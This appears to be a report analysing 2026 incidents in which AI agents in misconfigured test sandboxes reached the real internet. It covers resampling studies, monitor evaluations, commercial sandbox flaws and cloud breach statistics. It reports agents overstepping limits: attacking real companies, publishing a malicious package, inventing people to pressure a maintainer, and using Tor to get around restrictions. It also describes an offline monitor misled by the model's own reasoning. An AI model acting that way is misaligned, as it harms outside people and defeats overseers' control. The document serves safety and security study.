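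Labs can learn little from this case about how to choose vendors. Modal was not supplying OpenAI's test environment, so OpenAI could have prevented the takeover only by keeping its agents off the internet, not by vetting Modal more carefully.

### The UK institute's open network

AISI deliberately left its network open so that agents could download tools. It ran a single evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

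The rate at AISI was ten runs out of 122, or about one in 12. That is far above Irregular's overall rate of fewer than one in 10,000, but every run at AISI had an open connection. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate at AISI was nine runs out of 43, or about one in five.

The two organisations' figures are not strictly comparable. AISI counted some fairly mild actions, such as registering accounts with outside services. Errors in some of its prompts led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. The runs also influenced one another, because agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Even so, a gap this large suggests incidents are far more common when the connection is open.

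AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The actions began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, on the morning of July 28. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used only ordinary web connections, which AISI allowed, the activity might have gone on longer. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff had also traced an alert to a particular test on June 27, but they let the run continue.

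AISI's environment was also a third-party environment for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to OpenAI, AISI told it about the incident on August 3, six days after finding it. Pre-run validation would not have helped, because the network was open as AISI intended. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A lab can catch this sort of error only if it asks what an evaluator has chosen to allow and considers whether that still makes sense for the model it is handing over.

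### Anthropic's own sandboxes

Anthropic found that it had made configuration errors too. After the July incidents, it ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It does not say how many errors there were or how long they lasted, so readers cannot tell from these findings whether its own staff make fewer mistakes than its vendors.

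Anthropic's training environments give some idea of how common setup errors can be. During a freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems including cheatable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Many of these faults could not have let an agent out, so the figure is not a rate of containment failures. Anthropic says it had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and Irregular's chief executive also cited time pressure.

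Anthropic's errors may have done less damage partly because it had other barriers. As part of a security drive that began in early April, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a mistake in one sandbox does not by itself open a path to the internet. At Irregular, by contrast, Anthropic admits that it relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic does not offer this explanation for the difference, and its own misconfigurations may simply have been less serious.

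Anthropic also writes that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" in the incidents at Irregular. That is a fair description of its own network, but it is too favorable to its practices, since Anthropic says its spring security work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

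### Claude Mythos and Kimi K3

Vendors played a part in the reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, but that case involved people gaining access to the model rather than an agent escaping. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a member of the group responsible was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments.

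According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, and Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. If these reports are right, one supplier's access and another's leaked data helped the group get in. Anthropic needed tighter control over who could use the model. Limits on outbound connections would not have stopped the group.

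The security firm Frontier Security made the August disclosure about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after testing it. The model is free to download, so outsiders can test it without Moonshot's help. Frontier built its sandbox with AISI's Inspect software, and a misconfiguration left outbound access open, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Kimi found that it could reach GitHub and downloaded the test's answers, but it did not attack anyone.

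According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier called the open connection a leak in the sandbox, while AISI pointed to the responsibility of Inspect's users. AISI seems to have the better case, since the reported cause was a network setting, not a flaw in Inspect. Frontier's lapse did no damage to outsiders, but it was the same kind of mistake that Irregular, also a specialist tester, made.

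### Vendor-run and in-house environments compared

OpenAI's case shows that a lab can lose control of its agents even when no evaluation vendor is involved. Bringing all tests in-house would not solve the problem, and labs would lose the independent checks that outside evaluators provide. It is unknown whether vendors make more configuration errors than labs do, because the known cases are few and came to light when somebody searched old records or an agent did something conspicuous.

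The clearest disadvantage of a vendor's environment is that the lab's other defences do not cover it. Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic and its access to its own network logs protected tests on its own machines, but not tests at Irregular. A vendor can build equivalent defences, and a lab can insist on them, but neither happens automatically.

An operator may not notice a problem quickly even in an environment it runs itself. OpenAI owned every relevant log and saw signs of trouble in May, but it did not cut off its agents until July 20. AISI took three days. Nobody noticed the January intrusion at Irregular until August. Information failed to pass between teams even within OpenAI, so it is no surprise that Anthropic and Irregular, two separate companies, misunderstood each other. Using a vendor adds another point where a warning or an assumption can get lost.

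In the table, durations run from the first known use of the fault or opening to the last known use or the repair.

| Case | Who ran the environment | Type of fault | Who detected it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at Irregular | Evaluation vendor | Misconfiguration: open outbound connection | Anthropic, from old transcripts | At least January to early July |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI, with JFrog's software | Vulnerabilities, made worse by a shared login and a connected server | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | May 26 to July 20, with a break from July 5 to 8 |
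| Application on Modal | Modal's customer | Misconfiguration (no login) and a vulnerability in the customer's code | Hugging Face and OpenAI, during their investigations | At least July 9 to 12 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Deliberate internet access without live monitoring of the test | The institute's general security monitoring | July 25 to 28 |
| Anthropic's internal tests | Anthropic | Misconfigurations | Anthropic, from old transcripts | Not disclosed |
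| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, the tester | Misconfiguration: open outbound connection | Frontier Security | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A vendor of Anthropic | Unauthorised access by people | Press report | Launch day until at least the press report |

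## Tests of whether models, monitors and sandboxes make up for a vendor's error

A well-trained model, a monitor or a good sandbox might make up for a vendor's mistake, because an open connection does harm only if a model uses it and nothing stops the model. Anthropic and AISI have tested models for this by replaying the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic has also run its monitors over the old transcripts. Some of these safeguards would have helped, but none of them justifies leaving a vendor's network unchecked.

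### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

Much of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September assessment, relies on resampling. Researchers cut off an incident's transcript just before an important action, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue. They do this many times, and another model grades whether each continuation includes the harmful action. In longer continuations, a Claude model simulates the computers' responses, so nothing reaches the internet. If the researchers add evidence that a target is real and the model attacks just as often, a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real was probably not its main reason for attacking.

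Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, from the point where it was about to commit to that plan. When they added signs that it was on the real internet, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of continuations with or without those signs. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

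Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The original Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so this decline is another reason to doubt that a clearer prompt would have kept the models off the internet. However, a rule in the opening prompt might have a stronger effect than a reminder in the middle of a run.

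In July, the internal research model had seemed to be the one that behaved well, because it stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of the runs would still be going after 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

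This model had reason to look elsewhere because the test environment, as configured, had shut down its target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working. In one rerun, the researchers offered it a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment failed, and it quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the offer came later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The early Claude Opus 4.6 behind the January incident had tried to quit after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. The model tried seven more times during the run. The people who build a test can give it a working exit with little effort.

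Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding a registration record for a long-established business made no real difference: the model still interacted with the site in about two thirds of continuations. A banner prohibiting access cut that rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were limited to reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

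The statements that worked best told the model that it had reached a real and forbidden system. They are of little practical use here, because an operator who knows enough to say this can end the run instead.

### AISI's replays with other labs' models

The problem extends beyond Anthropic's tests and models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious part of AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

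Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said it would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test.

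These results are worse than Anthropic's, in which a plain statement that the target was real always stopped the original plan. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had read, while AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. A lab should not expect a model to act on a fact merely because it can state that fact correctly when asked.

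### Replication rates and what they are worth

Anthropic also built new simulated tests that start from the beginning. The closest to the Irregular case is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like breaking into an outsider's system, planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Over 150 runs, the rate of severely harmful runs was 82 percent for Mythos 5, 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12 percent.

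A second test used ordinary coding and data work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70 percent, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, no released model repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38 percent of runs.

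Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. The program that runs these simulations is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often models face an impossible task with unclear limits in real work. The results are also hard to interpret because in every severely harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model that would never harm a real company might reasonably behave differently in an obvious simulation.

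Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation. They are clearly right in the narrower case of a vendor's error. A vendor's test is a simulation, and is usually described as one in the prompt, but part of it may be connected to the real world by mistake. A model that behaves well only when it is sure that everything around it is real offers little protection against such a mistake.

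The newer models have improved, but unevenly. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 in the Mythos 5 transcript at the point of decision, Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, but it almost never declined in the internal research model's transcript. Testing only the first situation would have badly misled a lab about the second.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic viewed the incidents as mainly an operational failure because it had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which arguably gave them good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. It changed its view in September after finding that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, still trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

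One comparison behind this change is weaker than it looks. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs from its run one at a time, they judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said so in only 1 percent of its actions. But the copies apparently did not see the original prompt, so part of the gap may come from Anthropic's false statement about internet access. The resampling is better evidence because the model had the same prompt. It often acknowledged that the target might be real, and went ahead about as often as before.

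Both explanations can be true because the incidents needed both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. A more careful model would have prevented some of them even on the same open network. At the decision point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 refrained in about 23 percent of reruns, compared with about 85 percent for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic is responsible for the second cause. While training Mythos 5, it had a few early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. It has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

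Because the failure involved reckless models as well as operational mistakes, a vendor can't fix its side just by correcting the network settings and making sure the prompt matches them. It also has to assume that a model may find and use any opening, especially when its target has stopped working. The vendor can't retrain the model and may have no warning about its habits, since Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The models' recklessness doesn't excuse the open connection, but it makes the same configuration error more dangerous than it would be with a cautious model. AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson from its own incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

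### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic tested four kinds of monitor on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors are meant to halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Its cyber classifiers block hacking requests to released models. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, checks each action before the model takes it and can block it. The offline monitor reads transcripts after a run ends.

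| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, share of actions refused | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% of attack actions | Missed: flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Not reported | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged nothing |

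The live monitors did best, and they are the most relevant to a vendor's error because they can act before much damage occurs. Anthropic says they catch this behaviour reliably but gives no rates. It also built them after the incidents, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of escape.

The cyber classifiers' perfect record is of limited use because they would have blocked the entire test. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Auto mode also flags too much for this work, yet it would have let through nearly everything the internal research model did. Anthropic suspects that this model's activity looked too much like a normal exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block.

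The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most worrying result. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions. But removing the reasoning would have made detection worse for the internal research model, because the monitor detected the harm only when the model described it. A lab would probably need to check transcripts both with and without the reasoning.

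This also means a lab cannot treat the model and the monitor as independent safeguards. The reasoning that leads a model to carry out an attack may also lead the monitor not to flag it. Even if an offline monitor had flagged the attack, the alert would have come too late to protect the systems that ran the malicious package.

### Flaws in commercial sandboxes

A sandbox can enforce only the rules its customer sets. Vercel, a cloud company that rents sandboxes for running AI-written code, lets customers block all outgoing traffic or permit only listed destinations. By default, its sandboxes, like Modal's, have unrestricted access to the public internet, according to Vercel's documentation.

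Customers who do set a restriction depend on Vercel's software to apply it. In August, Tuttle (2026) explained in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that Vercel's firewall runs outside the virtual machine holding the agent. A caption in his post reads, "code inside the sandbox cannot modify or bypass the boundary". Two months later, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in the network filter that could let an agent send information to unapproved destinations. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule this out.

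Vercel's reply is known only through AIR, whose co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley and does not appear to have announced a fix since.

Hoffman compared the risk to small versions of the Hugging Face incident. That seems overstated, because the evidence AIR has described concerns leaked data, whereas in the Hugging Face attack agents ran code on someone else's machines. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells security. Still, the finding matters to any lab that relies on a list of approved destinations, because a simple pre-run check would miss the flaw. Nothing in the report suggests that the flaw affects sandboxes that block all outgoing traffic.

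According to Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked*, the company had Kimi K3 try to escape its sandbox, and the model failed. In August, Vercel opened a $1 million program to pay outsiders who found flaws. By early October, a researcher in that program had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the Linux component that separates virtual machines from the computer running them. Many other companies also rely on KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive confirming the flaw. One model's failure to escape is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is secure, and a vendor without a program like Vercel's may not know about its flaws.

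Products with safer defaults, such as Docker's, have flaws too. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes one that could have sent developers' access keys to an attacker without appearing in the security logs. Docker fixed it on November 30. GitLab's *Advisory Database* lists a low-severity fault, since patched, in a sandbox tool that Anthropic publishes. Each of these reports concerns a vulnerability, and none involves an agent that escaped. They give labs a reason to put a second barrier around a vendor's sandbox, but they do not show that software flaws cause more escapes than wrong settings do.

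### Few incidents and no real internet

The detailed findings about models come from only three transcripts, one per model, which Anthropic resampled. For Opus 4.7, it chose the run with the most aggressive actions out of four. Models did most of the grading because there was too much output for people to check. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, which is sensible for all of these figures.

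Anthropic was also studying its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that the newer ones behave better. AISI's report is only a partial check, because AISI studied a different incident and worked closely with Anthropic, but it found similar faults in Mythos 5. Anthropic assessed that same incident separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents should be a stronger check, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The strength of that check will depend on the terms METR worked under. In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

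Researchers can't responsibly repeat these tests on the real internet, so they depend on simulations, which models are getting better at recognising. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it noticed the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

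## What breach data say about cloud misconfiguration and suppliers

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few to show how often companies leave systems open by mistake, or how long such mistakes usually last. Ordinary data breaches are far more numerous, and security companies have counted them for years, but their figures vary widely. Depending on the source, misconfiguration accounts for anything from less than 4 percent of breaches to about a fifth of intrusions, and suppliers play a part in 15 to 48 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in definitions. Nearly all the cases also involve outsiders gaining access to systems rather than agents getting out of them, which was the labs' problem.

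### How often misconfiguration lets attackers in

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), misconfiguration was the way in for 21 percent of intrusions into customers' systems on Google's own cloud in the second half of 2025. Over the same period, the share was 7 percent in breaches investigated by Mandiant, a Google-owned security business that works across all the major clouds and online software services.

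The two samples differ in both attackers and victims. Intruders on Google's cloud included opportunists who take over machines to mine cryptocurrency and will use any opening they find. Mandiant's clients had probably suffered something serious enough to call in specialists. Many of Mandiant's cases also involved services such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server or firewall to misconfigure. Identity problems, such as stolen passwords and callers tricking help-desk staff into resetting a login, accounted for 83 percent of Mandiant's cases.

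The share of cases attributed to misconfiguration also depends on how analysts label them. Mandiant's misconfiguration cases include intruders who found credentials in badly configured code repositories. When intruders used a stolen token to open a repository and found more credentials inside, Mandiant filed the case under stolen credentials. The figures for Google's own cloud list weak or absent credentials (27.2 percent) and exposed interfaces (4.9 percent) separately from misconfiguration. But a service that requires no password, like the one on Modal's platform that OpenAI's agents took over, is misconfigured in the ordinary sense. If all three categories counted as misconfiguration, the share would be 53 percent.

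Google Cloud reports that misconfiguration's share of cases fell from 29.4 percent in the first half of 2025 to about 21 percent in the second, and partly credits automated guardrails. The drop is weak evidence that guardrails helped. The published percentages match 10 of 34 cases in the first half and 17 of 81 in the second. If the samples were that small, the drop could easily be chance.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much larger sample and a much narrower definition. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, combines its own investigations with records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025.

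Verizon uses "misconfiguration" to mean putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. It counts this among miscellaneous errors, which accounted for 1,750 breaches, or about 8 percent of the total. Misconfiguration was the second most common error, after sending data to the wrong recipient. If few breaches involved both, misconfiguration caused less than 4 percent of all breaches. Verizon's widely quoted ranking of how attackers get in, which puts software vulnerabilities first at 31 percent, excludes breaches that began with an error, so misconfiguration could not have appeared in it.

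In the 2024 edition, miscellaneous errors made up 25 percent of breaches. Verizon has since added thousands of ransomware and extortion cases by expanding its bulk collection of records, which shrinks the share of every other category. A lower share for errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become more careful.

The latest edition of IBM's breach study covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathers the data through interviews, and IBM sponsors and analyses the study. Just over 20 percent of the organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications, and cloud misconfiguration was a cause in 27 percent of those. That is only about 33 organisations, or between 5 and 6 percent of the sample.

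The chart of attack routes in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* has no entry for misconfiguration, so it doesn't show how often misconfiguration leads to breaches in general. A company that had left a database open would presumably be counted under another heading, such as insider error or system error.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveys opinion instead. For its 2026 ranking, it asked 507 security professionals about 23 issues, according to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026). Identity and access management took first place from misconfiguration, which had overtaken it two years earlier, according to THE Journal's *Human Factor Moves to Top Cloud Threat in Cloud Security Alliance Report* (2024). These changes may reflect recent headlines as much as any change in attacks, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart first and second place are.

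Scanning companies count open settings whether or not anyone has exploited them. In *2026 Cloud Security Index*, Andrew (2026) compares the faults found on the three largest clouds and reports that those common on AWS barely overlap with those on Google Cloud. A checklist written for one cloud may therefore miss the usual mistakes on another, which matters to a lab whose vendors rent from different providers. Andrew also writes that misconfiguration is "consistently where cloud breaches start", but an index of faults cannot establish that, and Google's figures support it only under the broadest definition. Andrew works for Intruder, a security vendor that gains if customers believe the claim.

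Academic scans avoid the commercial interest but have their own sampling problem. In the peer-reviewed study *Stratosphere* (2021), Cable, Gregory and colleagues searched for open cloud storage with a program that had learned how people name storage folders. They concluded that earlier surveys had underestimated the problem because they tried only simple, easily guessed names.

### How often a supplier is involved

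Verizon found third-party involvement in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent a year earlier. Its definition is broad, covering any breach in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a product the victim had bought, stole the victim's data from a supplier's systems, or came in through a supplier's connection to the victim. By this definition, the flaws in JFrog's package server would have made OpenAI's case a third-party breach even though OpenAI ran the server itself.

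Mandiant's comparable figure is 21 percent, which covers only cases where attackers abused a trusted relationship with another company. In one campaign, attackers obtained access tokens for Salesloft Drift, an add-on to Salesforce, and used them to copy data from many firms. Mandiant counts tampered software separately, at 3 percent. IBM's 2025 edition attributed 15 percent of breaches to a compromised vendor or supply chain. According to the security vendor Cycode, this was again the second most common route in the 2026 edition.

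Campaigns like the one against Salesloft Drift make these shares harder to interpret. One supplier's failure produces a separate breach at each customer, so a few bad incidents can raise the supplier share steeply even if suppliers fail no more often. Several labs had a similar experience with Irregular.

Verizon's data include only attacks that succeeded, that someone noticed, and whose records reached one of Verizon's contributors. Suppliers that had no breach don't appear, so the data can't show how often suppliers fail. A lab therefore should not read 48 percent as the chance that one of its vendors will cause a breach, a mistake that Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist, warns against in an appendix to Verizon's report.

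IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) bears more directly on whether labs should bring their tests in-house. It reports similar rates of security incidents for open-source AI and for AI from third-party vendors, and concludes that how a company manages its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. That seems reasonable, but the comparison covers ordinary companies that use AI, which may differ in many ways from labs that test it. IBM also has a commercial interest here, since the same page advertises its data-security products.

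The table sets the main figures side by side. The share for Verizon's misconfiguration cases is an estimate from its ranking of errors.

| Source | What it counts | Sample | Misconfiguration | Supplier involved | Sells security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Confirmed breaches | More than 22,000 | Less than 4% | 48% | Yes |
| IBM, 2026 edition | Breached organisations | 602 | 27% of breaches of AI systems | Second most common route | Yes |
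| IBM, 2025 edition | Breached organisations | 600 | No category | 15% | Yes |
| Google Cloud, own platform | Intrusions into customers' systems | Possibly 81 | 21% | No category | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cases | Incidents on major clouds and software services | Not stated | 7% | 21% | Yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance, via Campus Technology | Professionals' opinions | 507 | Ranked below identity | Among the top concerns | No |

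### How long faults and intrusions last

Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report used a research partner's records from inside third-party companies' cloud accounts, whereas earlier editions relied on scans from outside. These companies took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions, and a large share of the rest remained open. They took about a month to fix half of the faults in multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

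Verizon suggests that the difference arises because everyone agrees an account should require a second proof of identity, but it is hard to say which of a cloud's thousands of permissions are excessive. Outbound access could be either a clear fault or a matter of judgment. If a test needs some access, someone has to decide how much is too much, and excessive access may last longer because nobody is sure it is a fault.

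Estimates of how long intruders stay unnoticed differ even more than the shares. IBM's 2026 average for identifying and containing a breach is 247 days, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Mandiant's median for 2025 is 14 days, but it covers only the time before discovery. IBM's figure also includes containment, which took 60 of the 241 days in the 2025 edition, and it is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up. Mandiant's median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under false identities.

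Breaches through suppliers last longer than average in IBM's data. They lasted 267 days in the 2025 edition and 258 in the 2026 edition, according to Cycode. IBM says these attackers are harder to detect because they exploit trust between a vendor and its customer. The January intrusion at Irregular took a similar time to come to light.

### The claim that customers cause 99 percent of failures

Security companies often say that 99 percent of cloud security failures are the customer's fault, a figure that comes from a forecast by Gartner, a technology research and advisory company. Gartner's predictions for 2016 put the customer's share at 95 percent through 2020, and its article *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019) raised it to 99 percent through 2025. Gartner was advising executives who distrusted the cloud to worry less about the providers and more about their own use of the service.

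The 2019 forecast was about who would be at fault and didn't single out misconfiguration, but the claim has changed as others have repeated it. Kratikal, a security vendor, moves the date to 2026 and adds that misconfiguration will be the driving factor. Qualysec, another vendor, calls misconfiguration the main cause of cloud breaches worldwide and credits a "Gartner Cloud Misconfiguration Study".

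Google's figures for its own cloud are surprisingly close to the forecast. Software flaws, poor credentials, misconfiguration and exposed interfaces account for 97.5 percent of the intrusions, and the customer is responsible for all four under the usual division of duties. Google says the attacks on software did not breach its core infrastructure.

However, this result depends largely on how duties are divided. For example, attackers were using React2Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for building websites, to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Customers who had not patched by then were responsible for the software, but blaming them for the intrusion seems harsh. Google also has a stake in the question it is judging.

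Mandiant's cases fit the forecast less well. If companies that supply online software count as cloud providers, then providers had a part in far more than 1 percent of failures. The largest cloud providers have also had security failures of their own. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

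For a lab, the main problem with the claim is that the "customer" may be its evaluation vendor. An open connection on machines the vendor rents would count among the 99 percent, yet the lab may have no way to see the setting, let alone change it. Even if the forecast were exactly right, a lab would have reason to worry about its vendors as well as itself.

### Capital One, 2019

The best-known cloud misconfiguration shows how hard it can be to blame a breach on one setting. In March 2019, a former AWS employee copied data on about 106 million customers and credit card applicants of Capital One, an American bank that stored the data on AWS. The account below is based on the US prosecutors' complaint and later statements by the bank and Amazon.

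Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that screens web traffic, on a machine rented from AWS. The bank had configured the firewall in a way that let outsiders relay requests through it to addresses inside AWS. The attacker used it to reach the metadata service, which supplies a machine with temporary credentials, and obtained the credentials.

Capital One had given the firewall permission to list and read its storage, though a firewall has no need to read customers' files. The attacker used those credentials to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from them.

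Capital One was responsible for both faulty settings. The metadata service belonged to AWS and worked as designed, although the design made the bank's first mistake much more damaging. The attacker took the data on March 22 and 23, and Capital One didn't notice for almost four months, until a stranger who had seen evidence of the theft on GitHub emailed the bank on July 17. The bank confirmed the theft two days later.

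In November 2019, AWS released a new version of the metadata service that blocks most relayed requests of this kind, but customers could keep using the old one. AWS later announced that machine types released from mid-2024 would use only the new version by default, which makes the same mistake less dangerous for customers who keep that setting. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million, partly because the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud.

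OpenAI's package server failed in a similar way seven years later. Capital One's attacker got in by having a trusted machine make requests to places the attacker could not reach directly. OpenAI's agents used the package server in the same way to escape containment.

Neither of the large breach studies would have captured the case well. It does not fit Verizon's definition of misconfiguration, because the bank's storage was not open to the internet, and would more naturally count as hacking. IBM's 2025 sample includes only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, which excludes any breach close to this size.

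### Microsoft's AI researchers, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published a GitHub page with a link for downloading models stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained an access token, a string that gives anyone who has it whatever permissions its creator chose. The researchers meant to share a set of models, but the token covered the entire storage account.

The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token also allowed users to change and delete files, so an attacker could have replaced the models with altered ones for other people to download.

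The token was due to expire in October 2021, but Microsoft extended it to 2051. Wiz, a cloud security vendor, found the link in June 2023 and reported it on June 22. Microsoft revoked the token two days later, nearly three years after publishing it. Microsoft said no customer data had been exposed.

Microsoft was both the cloud provider and the customer, so the exposure did not result from a misunderstanding between companies. The researchers controlled the setting, and the security staff could barely see it. According to Wiz, Azure had no central list of such tokens because users generated them from the account's key without creating a record in Azure. An automated scan had flagged the link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the alert as a false positive.

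After Wiz's report, GitHub extended its scanning for leaked credentials to cover tokens with overly broad permissions or distant expiry dates. This should catch similar links, but only those posted on GitHub.

Breach counts can also leave out exposures like the one at Microsoft. Verizon counts a breach only when an unauthorised party has definitely obtained data, so the Microsoft exposure would not have counted, however long it had lasted, until someone outside the company was known to have opened the files.

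### What carries over to AI agents

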